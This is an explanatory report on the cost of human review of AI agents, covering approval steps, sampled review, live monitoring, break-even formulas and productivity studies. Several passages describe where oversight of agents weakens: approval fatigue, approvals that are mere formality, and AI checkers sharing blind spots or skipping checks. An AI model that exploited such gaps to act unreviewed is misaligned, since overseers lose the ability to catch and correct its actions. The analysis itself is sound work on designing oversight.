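# Human oversight of autonomous AI agents: what review costs and how much of the agents' value survives it

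## What agents, oversight and realised value mean

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using software tools, without a person spelling out each step. Firms use agents to repair software, answer customers' questions, sort email and assemble documents. Agents make mistakes, some of them expensive, so firms pay people to oversee them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight broadly, as the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. Human review is narrower: a person inspects an agent's planned action or finished work and can reject or change it. Both take paid staff time, which offsets part of the labour the agent saves, and the agent may sit idle until the person has finished.

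The word "agent" has no settled meaning. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare two AI companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own process and tool use. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) draw a more practical line in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise agents, and did not count tools that only auto-complete code as agents. That distinction seems right for oversight, because an auto-complete suggestion does nothing until the programmer accepts it, whereas an agent's command may already have run by the time anyone reviews it.

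### One software fix, from instruction to release

Most of the usable evidence on review comes from software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from the company's business customers and found that nearly half were for software engineering. Programmers also had a formal review process before agents arrived, and it leaves records.

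A software project's files are stored in a repository. To change them, a programmer first makes a branch, a separate copy to work in, and saves the changes there as "commits". The programmer then opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* describes as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch into another. (GitHub hosts repositories and sells the agent in the example below.) Colleagues comment on the proposal line by line, and automated tests run against it. Merging means accepting the change into the main body of code. A merged fix may not reach customers until the next release, which GitHub's *About releases* describes as a packaged version of the software that other people can download and use.

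Now suppose that an online shop's invoices show the wrong date, and a developer hands the fault to GitHub's agent, Copilot cloud agent.

1. The developer gives the instruction, either by assigning the agent a written-up fault (an "issue") or by typing a prompt. A prompt leaves more room to step in. By default the agent then works on a branch that the developer can inspect and redirect before any pull request exists, while an assigned issue always produces a pull request, according to GitHub.
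2. The agent explores the code, edits it and runs tests in a temporary environment of its own. The developer can follow the logs and steer the session, as GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* sets out.
3. The agent pushes its change to the pull request and adds the developer as reviewer, which triggers GitHub's notification. Review latency starts here: the time from the agent's request to the reviewer's decision, queue included.
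4. A person decides whether the project's automated workflows may run on the change. These can have access to passwords and other secrets, so by default nothing runs until someone presses "Approve and run workflows".
5. The developer reads the change and accepts it, corrects it or sends it back. In a repository that requires approvals, the approval of the developer who set the task does not count towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, so a second person has to read it too.
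6. Someone merges the fix, and later someone includes it in a release. Either can still hold it back.

Step 5 can repeat. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after each correction they felt they had to reread the whole change, since the agent might have altered something elsewhere. A one-line date fix can therefore take up two people's time, and one of them may have to read the change more than once.

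### Four forms of oversight

Practitioners use overlapping labels for human oversight. Mondaq's *Keeping AI Agents From Going Rogue* reports that Sagar Shah of the consultancy McKinsey distinguished three roles at a London conference: a human "in command" approves every binding action, one "in the loop" redirects the agent as it works, and one "on the loop" supervises and steps in when needed. Mitchell and colleagues use "in the loop" for nearly any active participation, including approval. It is clearer to sort oversight by when the person checks the agent's work and whether the agent has to wait.

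| Form | What the person does | When the agent waits | What an error can do before the person sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | Judges one proposed step, such as a command or a payment | At every step that needs approval | Nothing |
| Review of finished work before release | Judges the whole result, then accepts, corrects or returns it | At the end, and again after each correction | Waste the agent's effort |
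| Sampled review afterwards | Inspects a share of completed work | Never | Take full effect |
| Live monitoring with power to stop | Follows the work and decides when to interrupt | Only when the person stops it | Whatever happens before the person reacts |

Approval before each action demands the most attention. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for permission before every file write and every command, so "you can't kick off a large task and walk away", as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) put it. Users approved 97% of those requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, which suggests that people push back more when they have something substantial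 to judge. Mitchell and colleagues call it "approval fatigue" when users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users of that product no longer normally approve every action. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several of its plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In auto mode, an automated classifier checks each action and blocks risky ones. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The programmer and writer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. This report does not count automated checks as human review.

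When a person reviews finished work, the wait comes at the end, and they can judge the result as a whole. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues discussed this form of oversight most, but varied widely in how thoroughly they did it. One read and approved every line, while another, who was building throwaway prototypes for demonstrations, was happy to let the agent "run wild". Most of the effort goes into understanding code that the reviewer did not write. One developer spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change something as small as a font size.

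Sampled review costs little and delays nothing, but it is mainly a way of measuring errors. If an agent completes 1,000 tasks and gets 2% of them wrong, a reviewer who checks one task in twenty will find, on average, one of the 20 errors, after it has taken effect, and miss the other 19. The firm can use the results to estimate the error rate and decide how much checking the agent needs.

The evidence on live monitoring conflicts. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving steps to active monitoring. In interviews from mid-2025, however, Dhanorkar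 and colleagues found that developers rarely watched their agents in real time, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted.

Both could be right. Users in Anthropic's data interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). A user can notice a stuck agent without reading its log. Interruption rates therefore show that people are present, but not that they would spot a bad command in time. However, the interviews covered only 17 developers, 12 of them at one company, so they can't establish how common close watching is.

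None of the four forms includes the time people spend before the agent starts. Dhanorkar and colleagues also count this time as oversight, during which developers write standing instructions, argue over plans with the agent and split large tasks into pieces small enough to check. Some developers doubted that an agent needing so much guidance was worth using. A full account of the time review takes has to include these hours.

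### Scope limits

A scope limit restricts the tools, data, spending, running time or number of steps available to an agent. Copilot cloud agent can change only one repository per run, works on one branch at a time, opens one pull request per task and stops after 59 minutes, a limit that customers cannot extend. None of these limits needs a reviewer to enforce it. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose that developers write such limits into an application's specification, alongside the checkpoints where execution pauses for a person.

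Limits also reduce an agent's value by ruling out some work. If the invoice fault came from two repositories, Copilot could not repair both in one run. But limits can prevent the worst mistakes. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a firm can choose who must approve an action, but whether anyone can undo it depends on the action itself and how practical it is to reverse. A senior manager's approval doesn't make a deleted database easier to restore. Removing the agent's permission to delete it protects the database and leaves one fewer action to review.

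### Strict oversight

Strict oversight means that a person must approve every consequential action or output before it takes effect. Only the first two forms in the table can meet this requirement, because sampling and monitoring let work take effect before a person approves it.

The number of approvals then depends on how a firm defines "consequential". If every tool call counts, 1,000 calls need 1,000 approvals. If only irreversible actions count, the number may be about eight, since Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample appeared irreversible. That estimate is rough, because Anthropic had its own model classify close to a million calls, each seen in isolation. Reversible actions can also do real damage. A shop can correct a wrong price, for example, but perhaps only after a few hundred people have bought at it. Most firms will need a threshold between these extremes,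 and finding it is hard. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe a level at which the user acts as "approver" of consequential actions, but they leave open how an agent should recognise such actions when the user hasn't listed them in advance.

A firm's oversight can also be strict only on paper. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than the policy states. It recommends collecting evidence such as how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject the agent's work, and how well reviewers do when someone checks a sample of their decisions.

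### Gross and realised value

Gross value is the worth of the work an agent produces. Realised value is the worth of the work the firm can use, minus the costs of computing, review, delay, rework and errors. For the invoice fault, the agent has produced the gross value once it writes a working fix. The realised value is that amount minus the computing bill, the cost of two reviewers' time, the cost of the wrong invoices sent while the pull request sat in a queue, the cost of any second round of corrections, and the damage from whatever the reviewers missed.

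Gross output and realised value can differ widely. A vice-president at the software firm Gearset, writing in TechRadar's *How far can AI coding agents go independently?*, imagines a team that normally produces ten changes for review and, with agents, produces 40. Suppose, for illustration, that its reviewers can get through 15 in the same period, a figure not in the article. Gross output has then quadrupled, but usable output has grown by only half, and 25 changes join the queue each period. A count of pull requests opened would show only the fourfold increase. GitHub also lets firms track pull requests merged and the median time to merge, which come closer to measuring realised value, though a merged change can still contain an error.

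Review can also be the largest running cost. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent, and computing 20 to 25%. At those shares, halving the price of computing would cut variable running costs by about an eighth at most, while halving the cost of review would cut them by more than a third. The figures are second-hand, cover only one agent, and don't show whether it paid for itself.

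People's capacity to verify an agent's work may limit how much of its gross value survives strict oversight. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of automating work keeps falling while the cost of verifying it rises, so that verification becomes the constraint on safe use. They expect many firms to respond by deploying work that nobody has verified.

Others argue instead that a firm can keep most of the value by reviewing only the few actions that need it. Pan would reserve human judgement for cases such as a suspected fraud or a large transfer to a new counterparty, and would let an agent assemble documents unreviewed within tight permissions. Anthropic, which has a stake because it sells agents, opposes requiring people to approve every action because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

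## Working out what an agent is worth after review

To estimate how much of an agent's gross value will survive review, a firm can compare the costs and benefits of three ways to do a single task: a person does it, an agent does it and nobody checks, or an agent does it and a person reviews the result.

### The account for one task

Suppose the task costs w when a person does it. By giving it to an agent the firm saves w, before any other costs. The account needs six more quantities:

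- c, the agent's computing cost
- r, the review cost, meaning the money value of the reviewer's time
- q, the cost of delay while the work waits for a reviewer
- p, the success rate, or share of tasks the agent completes correctly before any review
- d, the detection rate, or share of the agent's errors that a review catches
- L, the loss per error that takes effect undetected

If nobody reviews the work, the firm saves w, pays c, and loses L whenever the agent gets a task wrong. On average:

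Unreviewed value = w − c − (1 − p)L

With review, the firm also pays r + q on every task, including those the agent got right. When the agent has made an error, the reviewer catches it with probability d, and a person then redoes the task by hand at a cost of w. Otherwise the error gets through and costs L:

Reviewed value = w − c − r − q − (1 − p)[d·w + (1 − d)L]

Subtracting one from the other removes the first w and the c, and leaves a break-even rule. Review pays when

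r + q < (1 − p) · d · (L − w)

The left side is the cost of reviewing one task. The right side is the chance that the agent errs and the reviewer notices, multiplied by what the firm gains from catching the error. That gain is the cost of an undetected error, L, minus the cost of redoing the work, w. If an undetected error costs less than redoing the task, as a clumsy sentence in an internal memo might, no review is worth paying for, however quick.

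The rule doesn't include computing cost, so cheaper computing makes agents more attractive but doesn't affect whether to review them. The rule only compares using the agent with review to using it without. If either option's value is below zero, it is worse than leaving the task to a person.

### A $60 task

In a hypothetical case, a task takes a person an hour and costs $60. An agent does it for $3 and succeeds 80% of the time, and delay costs nothing. If the reviewer catches every error and a person redoes the failed work, the reviewed value is $60 − $3 − r − 0.2 × $60, or $45 − r, where r is the cost of review. At a dollar a minute, a ten-minute review leaves $35 of value and a thirty-minute review leaves $15. A forty-five-minute review leaves nothing, even though it takes less time than the task.

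The ten-minute review beats no review when L, the cost of an undetected error, is high enough. With perfect detection, L must exceed $110. If the reviewer catches only half the errors, the threshold is $160, and if the agent also improves to 98% success, it rises to $1,060. The table also shows the point at which the firm should go back to using a person.

| Success rate | Detection rate | Skip review if L is | Review if L is | Use a person if L is |
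|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | under $110 | over $110 | (never) |
| 80% | 50% | under $160 | $160 to $410 | over $410 |
| 98% | 50% | under $1,060 | $1,060 to $4,640 | over $4,640 |

So better agents weaken the case for reviewing everything, unless the firm also gives them higher-stakes work. Suppose L is $300 and the reviewer catches half the errors. At 80% success, review turns an average loss of $3 per task into a gain of $11. At 98%, the same review reduces the average gain from $51 to about $43.

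The last column shows that when errors are very expensive, a reviewer who misses half of them doesn't make the agent worth using. The firm then needs either a better reviewer or a person doing the task. Delay also matters more for good agents, because each dollar of q raises the threshold for review by $5 in the first row and by $100 in the last.

Some of the assumptions understate the agent's value. A reviewer may be able to repair a faulty result in fifteen minutes instead of starting again, which would raise the reviewed value with perfect detection from $35 to $44. The calculation also assumes that people make no mistakes. If a person gets 5% of these tasks wrong, with the same loss each time, the $410 limit in the second row rises to about $745, because the alternative to the agent is worse than assumed. However, reviewers sometimes reject good work, which lowers the agent's value. Redoing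 5% of the agent's correct results would cost another $2.40 per task.

### When the firm doesn't know p and d

Few firms will know the success rate and the detection rate separately. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes a method that needs neither. It divides the time a way of working saves per task by the number of extra errors it lets through, and calls the result the break-even defect cost. Dropping the ten-minute review in the first row of the table saves $10 of review and an average of $12 of redoing per task, but lets through 0.2 more errors. Dividing $22 by 0.2 gives $110, the same threshold as before. The firm only has to time both ways of working and audit the finished results of each.

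Lijo applies this to an experiment in which consultants worked on a problem chosen to be hard for the AI model GPT-4. Consultants who had the model and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes on average, compared with 37.7 minutes for those without it, but only 60.0% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5%. The model saved 11.5 minutes per consultant but raised the share of wrong answers by 24.5 percentage points, so using it was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to put right. Lijo remarks that few clients would accept that figure.

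The break-even rule also fixes a review at ten minutes, but a reviewer can read more or less closely. Lijo models checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely to turn up an error. In his example, an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, while a missed error means a loss of 600 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile only if the agent is wrong more than 0.85% of the time (5 / (600 − 10)). Under his formula, a reviewer should spend about 16 minutes on the work of an agent that errs 20% of the time, and about 4 minutes if it errs 2% of the time.

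On this model, a better agent should shorten reviews well before it ends them. As long as some checking is still worthwhile, 0.85% of work still goes out with an error however good the agent becomes, because the reviewer checks less as the agent improves. Lijo has not tested this on people, and the exact result depends on his assumption about how reviewers search for errors.

### The same account with real tasks

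In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI ran nearly the same calculation on professional work. They collected tasks from 44 occupations and had experts compare the models' results with those of human professionals. For a subset of 220 tasks, the work took a professional 404 minutes on average and cost $361. Judging a model's attempt took 109 minutes and cost $86.

GPT-5 produced its attempts 90 times faster than the professionals and 474 times more cheaply. Experts preferred its work to the professionals' 39% of the time. If an expert reviewed every attempt and redid the task by hand whenever the model's version wasn't better, the speed-up would fall from 90 times to 1.12, and the cost advantage from 474 times to 1.18.

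The $361 task now costs about $307: less than $1 for computing, $86 for review and $220 for redoing work. The firm saves about $54 per task, or 15% of the cost of doing the work by hand. GPT-4o, an older model, succeeded so rarely that using it this way took longer than working without AI.

That 15% is probably too low for current agents. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and the test counted an attempt as a failure unless it beat the professional's. When other experts looked at GPT-5's failures, they most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the human's. However, the calculation assumes that reviewers catch every failure, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts classed roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic.

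If the success rate rises to 90% and nothing else changes, redoing failed work costs $36 per task and the total cost falls to about $123, so the firm keeps about two thirds of the $361. Review makes up 70% of that $123. At a 100% success rate, the firm still pays $87 per task, nearly all of it for review.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, then

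Total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

However large s becomes, the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − f).

Suppose a job takes ten hours, two of which are review. Even if an agent did the other eight hours of work instantly, the two hours of review would remain, so the job could get at most five times faster. An agent that works twenty times faster than a person makes the whole job 4.2 times faster, and one that works a thousand times faster makes it 4.98 times faster. Halving the review to one hour would raise the limit from five times to ten.

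The ceiling is much lower when the agent speeds up only a small part of the job. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from chip design in which producing a candidate design takes 20% of the total time. Making that step twenty times faster speeds up the whole job by only 1.235 times, and even if the step took no time, the speedup would be only 1.25 times. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) applies the formula to AI-assisted work in general. He assumes that the novel part of a task needs human thought and that agents can divide the routine part among themselves.

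Reviewing an agent's work is often new work rather than part of the original job, because the reviewer has to understand something they didn't make. Lijo therefore instead defines the ceiling on the speed-up as the time the task takes by hand divided by the time a person spends instructing the agent, waiting for it and checking the result. On the GDPval figures, this ceiling is 3.56 times for GPT-5 and about 3.7 times for a model that answers instantly and is always right. For the $60 task with a ten-minute review, it is six times. If one task in five has to be redone by hand, the actual speed-up is about 2.7 times, ignoring the agent's running time.

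If a person must review every result, a firm can't escape the ceiling by doing more work instead of the same work faster, a possibility Liang raises for routine tasks. At 109 minutes per task, a reviewer gets through 4.4 GDPval tasks in an eight-hour day, while a professional working by hand completes about 1.2. The reviewer gets through 3.7 times as many, which equals the ceiling.

Amdahl's formula assumes that one stage finishes before the next begins. A reviewer can instead check the first part of a job while the agent works on the second, which shortens the wait without reducing anyone's hours. The formula can also overstate the time saved. As *Between Spark and Silicon* notes, a faster agent saves no time if the work was already finished before a fixed review slot. Even without a reviewer, speedups tend to fall short of the formula. In the experiments of *Language Model Teams as Distributed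 Systems* (2026), teams of AI models stayed below Amdahl's limit on tasks that divided cleanly between them, and gained almost nothing on tasks whose steps had to happen in order.

### Review as a running cost

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* gives a general estimate that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of customer-service tasks in banking. Wei You Pan cited these figures in The Business Times. McKinsey notes that tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, account for a larger share of costs in work such as writing code.

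Another McKinsey figure is easy to confuse with the oversight share. In July 2026, McKinsey Quarterly's *Is that AI agent worth it?* attributed about 60% of the cost of an agentic task to refining answers, meaning the checking, repairing and rechecking that follow a first attempt. The article lists this among the reasons companies' AI bills keep rising while token prices fall, so the figure seems to cover mostly the agent's own repeated attempts, which belong in c, and little of the reviewer's time. The article also reports that the computing cost of one programming task can vary by a factor of 30 between runs, so the $3 in the example above should be an average over many runs.

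Neither c nor r includes the cost of keeping the agent in service. McKinsey treats infrastructure and maintenance as fixed costs for each agent. It estimates that a conversational agent costs $10,000 to $15,000 a year if it signs up 2,500 bank customers, and $15,000 to $20,000 if it signs up 5,000. Doubling the number of customers therefore lowers the cost of each from $4–$6 to $3–$4. A firm with few tasks should add its share of these costs to c before relying on the calculation.

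The bank spends as little as it does on oversight because people review only some runs. For signing up new customers, McKinsey expects risk and other experts to review 10 to 20% of the agent's runs. If people review the same share of the customer-service agent's runs, and every review costs the same, reviewing all of them would multiply the variable running cost by between 4 and 7.5. This is a rough upper estimate, because the runs people review now are probably the difficult ones.

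Partial review can preserve a good deal of value. In an illustrative calculation by McKinsey, two to four human teams provide oversight, and the total cost of opening a customer's account falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30. McKinsey based the calculation on standard benchmarks, not a particular bank's records.

Reviewing only some tasks is better than reviewing all or none of them only if the firm chooses the right ones. Reviewing a random half yields the average of the reviewed and unreviewed values, which can't exceed the higher of the two. For the 98% agent, with a reviewer who catches half the errors and an L of $1,000, reviewing everything yields $36.40 per task and reviewing nothing yields $37. But if a tenth of the tasks contain half of the errors, and the firm can tell which tenth, reviewing only those yields an average of $40.70 per task overall.

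### Two costs moving at different speeds

The account so far describes one task at one moment. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Catalini, Hui and Wu, models a whole economy as agents improve, giving every task a cost to automate and a cost to verify.

The cost to automate is the task's difficulty divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge. Computing power and knowledge both grow, so this cost keeps falling. The cost to verify is the expert's wage multiplied by the feedback latency and divided by the expert's experience. Feedback latency is the time it takes to learn whether a result is right, which is milliseconds for a programming error that stops the code from running and years for a venture-capital investment. A long latency raises the cost even when the expert can read the work in minutes, because the expert remains answerable for as long as an error might stay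 hidden.

A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than paying a person. It can afford to verify the result when checking it costs less than the firm's verification budget, the most it will pay for safety. These two conditions sort tasks into four zones, shown here with an example of each.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes | A short program with good tests |
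| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No | A ten-year corporate strategy |
| Human Artisan Zone | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe |
| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No | Building trust within a team |

The verifiable share is the proportion of all tasks that fall in the Safe Industrial Zone. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of task, five of which people can afford to verify. At first agents can cheaply do four kinds, three of them verifiable, so the verifiable share is 30% and another 10% of tasks are in the Runaway Risk Zone. Computing then becomes cheaper, and agents can cheaply do eight kinds, four of them verifiable. The verifiable share rises from 30% to 40%, while the Runaway Risk Zone grows from 10% to 40%. Further progress in agents cannot raise the verifiable share above 50%.

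*Some Simple Economics of AGI* gives two reasons why the cost to verify could rise. First, people become experts by doing routine work, so if agents take over that work, fewer juniors will gain the experience needed to review. Second, more experienced reviewers are quicker, but their wages may increase faster than their speed. For example, if wages grow with experience to the power of 1.5, a reviewer with twice the experience costs 41% more per verified task.

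The name "Runaway Risk Zone" can mislead, however, because a task's zone alone doesn't show how much harm to expect. By the break-even rule, a firm's budget for reviewing a task should be (1 − p) · d · (L − w), less any cost of delay, so it shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable. With the 98% agent and an L of $1,000, the budget is $9.40 and a ten-minute review costs $10. The task counts as too expensive to verify, even though the average loss from errors is only $20 per task, against $200 for the agent that succeeded 80% of the time. Catalini, Hui and Wu allow for reliability elsewhere in the model, by multiplying the amount of unverified work by a measure of how far agents depart from what people want. The zone is more worrying where the firm's L leaves out harm to other people, since the firm will then budget too little for review.

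### Whether verification can become cheap

The model's gloomier predictions depend on the cost to verify falling slowly or not at all, which the formula doesn't require. Halving the feedback latency halves the cost to verify, just as doubling computing power halves the cost to automate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* lists several ways to do this, including better records of what an agent did and tamper-proof evidence of where its data came from. It also recommends simulated practice to replace the experience that juniors lose. The paper claims only that verification will lag unless firms and governments invest in it, not that it can't become cheap.

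Part of the asymmetry comes from how the model defines verification. Once a check becomes measurable, such as an automated test of a program, the model counts it as part of the agent's side of the work. Verification then includes only the checks that nobody has yet automated, so it stays expensive. The number of tasks that still need a human check matters more to a firm than this asymmetry, and automated tests can reduce that number considerably.

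Verification can already be very cheap when there is a reliable source to check against. Lijo had one AI model check short financial briefs written by another against the companies' official filings. He planted a single wrong figure in some of the briefs. A reviewer that looked up all nine relevant lines caught every planted error. The 540 sessions he analysed, including drafting, would have cost about $9 at list prices, or less than two cents each. But when he told the reviewer that 3% of briefs contained an error (the true figure was 30%), it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

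Catalini, Hui and Wu's more basic objection to using AI to check AI is that two similar models may share blind spots, so that the checker passes exactly the errors the other is prone to make. They assume a large penalty for this in their model but don't measure it. The reviewer in Lijo's test missed errors only when it hadn't looked at the relevant line, but Lijo had planted those errors himself, and planted errors can't show what both models would naturally miss. He had meant to study natural errors as well, but the drafting model made none in 140 briefs. Using that model with a reviewer cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model do the job alone and improved nothing, so even cheap review has to pass the break-even rule.

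Work that calls for judgement is harder to verify cheaply. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader to compare pieces of professional work. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. The grader comes close to replacing an expert's opinion at a fraction of the price, but both give a firm only limited assurance that a report is right.

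The premise looks wrong for invoices, financial figures and much of software, where someone can check a result against a source or a test within minutes, but right for corporate strategy and long-term investment, where the outcome takes several years and no tool can shorten the wait. A large share of professional work falls between these extremes. For that work, the 109 minutes that experts needed to review each GDPval task is a better starting estimate than either extreme, though nobody has yet shown how much reviewers can cut that time without missing more errors.

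## Measuring how much of the gain reaches finished work

The analysis so far covers one task at a time. After an agent finishes a task, someone usually still has to combine its work with other people's, test it and deliver it. To measure how much of the gain remains after those steps, a firm has to count output at several stages.

A count at one stage can also mislead, because AI tools may change what one unit contains. An agent could make the same repair to the invoice date in five lines of code or fifty, save it as one commit or six, and submit it as one pull request or three. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to earlier field studies that measured output in lines, commits or pull requests. Releases are harder to inflate, but counting them doesn't show how much each one contains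 or whether anybody uses it.

### From code written to software released

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured six stages at once for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They combined public activity with Microsoft's internal records of who used GitHub's AI products, and compared three generations of tool:

- Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types.
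- A supervised agent edits files while the developer follows its work and approves the changes.
- An autonomous agent takes a whole task and comes back with a pull request.

Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer who had opened a pull request at the same point in the calendar one year earlier. The one-year gap matters because by 2025 a developer with no visible AI use might well have been using it in private, and a comparison with such people would have hidden part of the effect. They then measured how much each adopter's weekly output had risen above its earlier average and subtracted the change for the matched developer. The figures below are for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial burst of experimenting was over.

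| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Output with all three (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | 1.3 |

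The last column adds up the three effects to give the study's main result: 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. The comparison is slightly unfair to autonomous agents because their commits count toward the 180%, but they can't issue releases themselves and so add nothing to the 30%. The gap is still very large without them, with developers making about 145% more commits and 30% more releases.

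People may take up new tools when they are about to be busy anyway. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid account, were more active for a short time, but the effect didn't last. Adopters of Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on different computers, settled at 23% more commits, though some of that increase may be a real benefit of Docker. Even if all of the 23% were an artefact of the method, it would explain only a small part of the 109% increase for supervised agents.

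The percentages are averages across people, but total output matters more to a firm. Suppose one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another from 100 to 110. The average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise only 11%. This matters because the least active quarter of developers gained most from supervised agents (217% more commits) and the most active quarter gained least (62%). A firm whose programmers already commit code every day should probably expect a gain closer to the lower figure.

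The estimate for releases is also the weakest of the six. Demirer and colleagues could calculate a percentage change only for people who had released something in the 11 weeks before adoption, roughly one in eight of those who adopted agents. Releases rose 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, but hardly at all among adopters of GitHub's supervised agent or OpenAI's Codex. The method can't distinguish differences between the tools from differences between the people who chose them.

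### Whether anyone uses the extra software

A release that nobody uses has no realised value, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. Apple's store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. Google's Android store began a modest recovery after a long decline. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no increase.

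Total use of new apps did not rise with their number. For each month's new apps, Demirer and colleagues added up the first three months of ratings on Apple's store or downloads on the Android and Chrome stores. The totals stayed level for Apple and Android and continued to fall for Chrome. During 2025, the share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. They conclude that the additional apps mostly aren't reaching users.

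That conclusion may be a little too strong. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with ten or more ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number of apps with ten or more ratings would still have risen by a third. People also have limited time to discover and try apps, so usage might stay flat even if the new apps were as good as the old ones. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate poor quality from crowding. App stores also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which matters more to most firms deploying agents.

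### An elasticity of 0.25

To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues model software production as a chain. At each stage, output from the previous stage combines with human effort, such as reviewing, coordinating or making design decisions. How much of a gain reaches the finished product depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If human effort becomes 1% more expensive relative to code, a firm that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of code to human effort by σ%. When σ is zero, more of one input is useless without more of the other. When σ is above one, plenty of code could largely make up for a shortage of reviewers.

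Suppose output from the earlier stage rises by a factor A, and human effort stays the same. Then

Gain at the next stage = [θ · A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

For small changes, the weight θ is the percentage by which the stage's output rises when the earlier stage's output rises by 1%. When σ is 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law. Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ is about 0.25, which makes ρ about −3 and the limit tighter.

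Suppose that code and human effort have equal weight in a single stage (θ = 0.5), and that the earlier stage produces 2.8 times as much as before, the figure for commits in the table.

1. Raise 2.8 to the power −3, which gives 0.046.
2. Average that with 1, which gives 0.523.
3. Raise 0.523 to the power −1/3, which gives 1.24.

So 2.8 times the input yields 1.24 times the output. With unlimited input, the first number falls to zero, the average falls to 0.5, and the output rises to only 1.26 times. Roughly tripling the earlier stage therefore gives nearly all the available benefit. Only more human effort, or a tool that helps with the later stage, can raise the limit. The equal weights are illustrative, not the study's estimate.

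Demirer and colleagues fitted a θ of 0.75 and a σ of 0.25 at each of the five steps from lines of code to releases. They used only the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps only with writing code. Applying the formula five times to a 228% increase in code gives 9% more releases, compared with a measured increase of 10%. On the same assumptions, unlimited code would also increase releases by only about 9%.

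The formula underestimates the effect of agents. Its fitted values imply that releases would rise 9% if supervised agents only wrote code, but releases rose 20%. The formula also underestimates files, commits and pull requests by about two thirds. Demirer and colleagues infer that agents help directly with some of the later stages, for example by summarising a change for the person reading it. The bottleneck is therefore moving to later stages as the tools improve.

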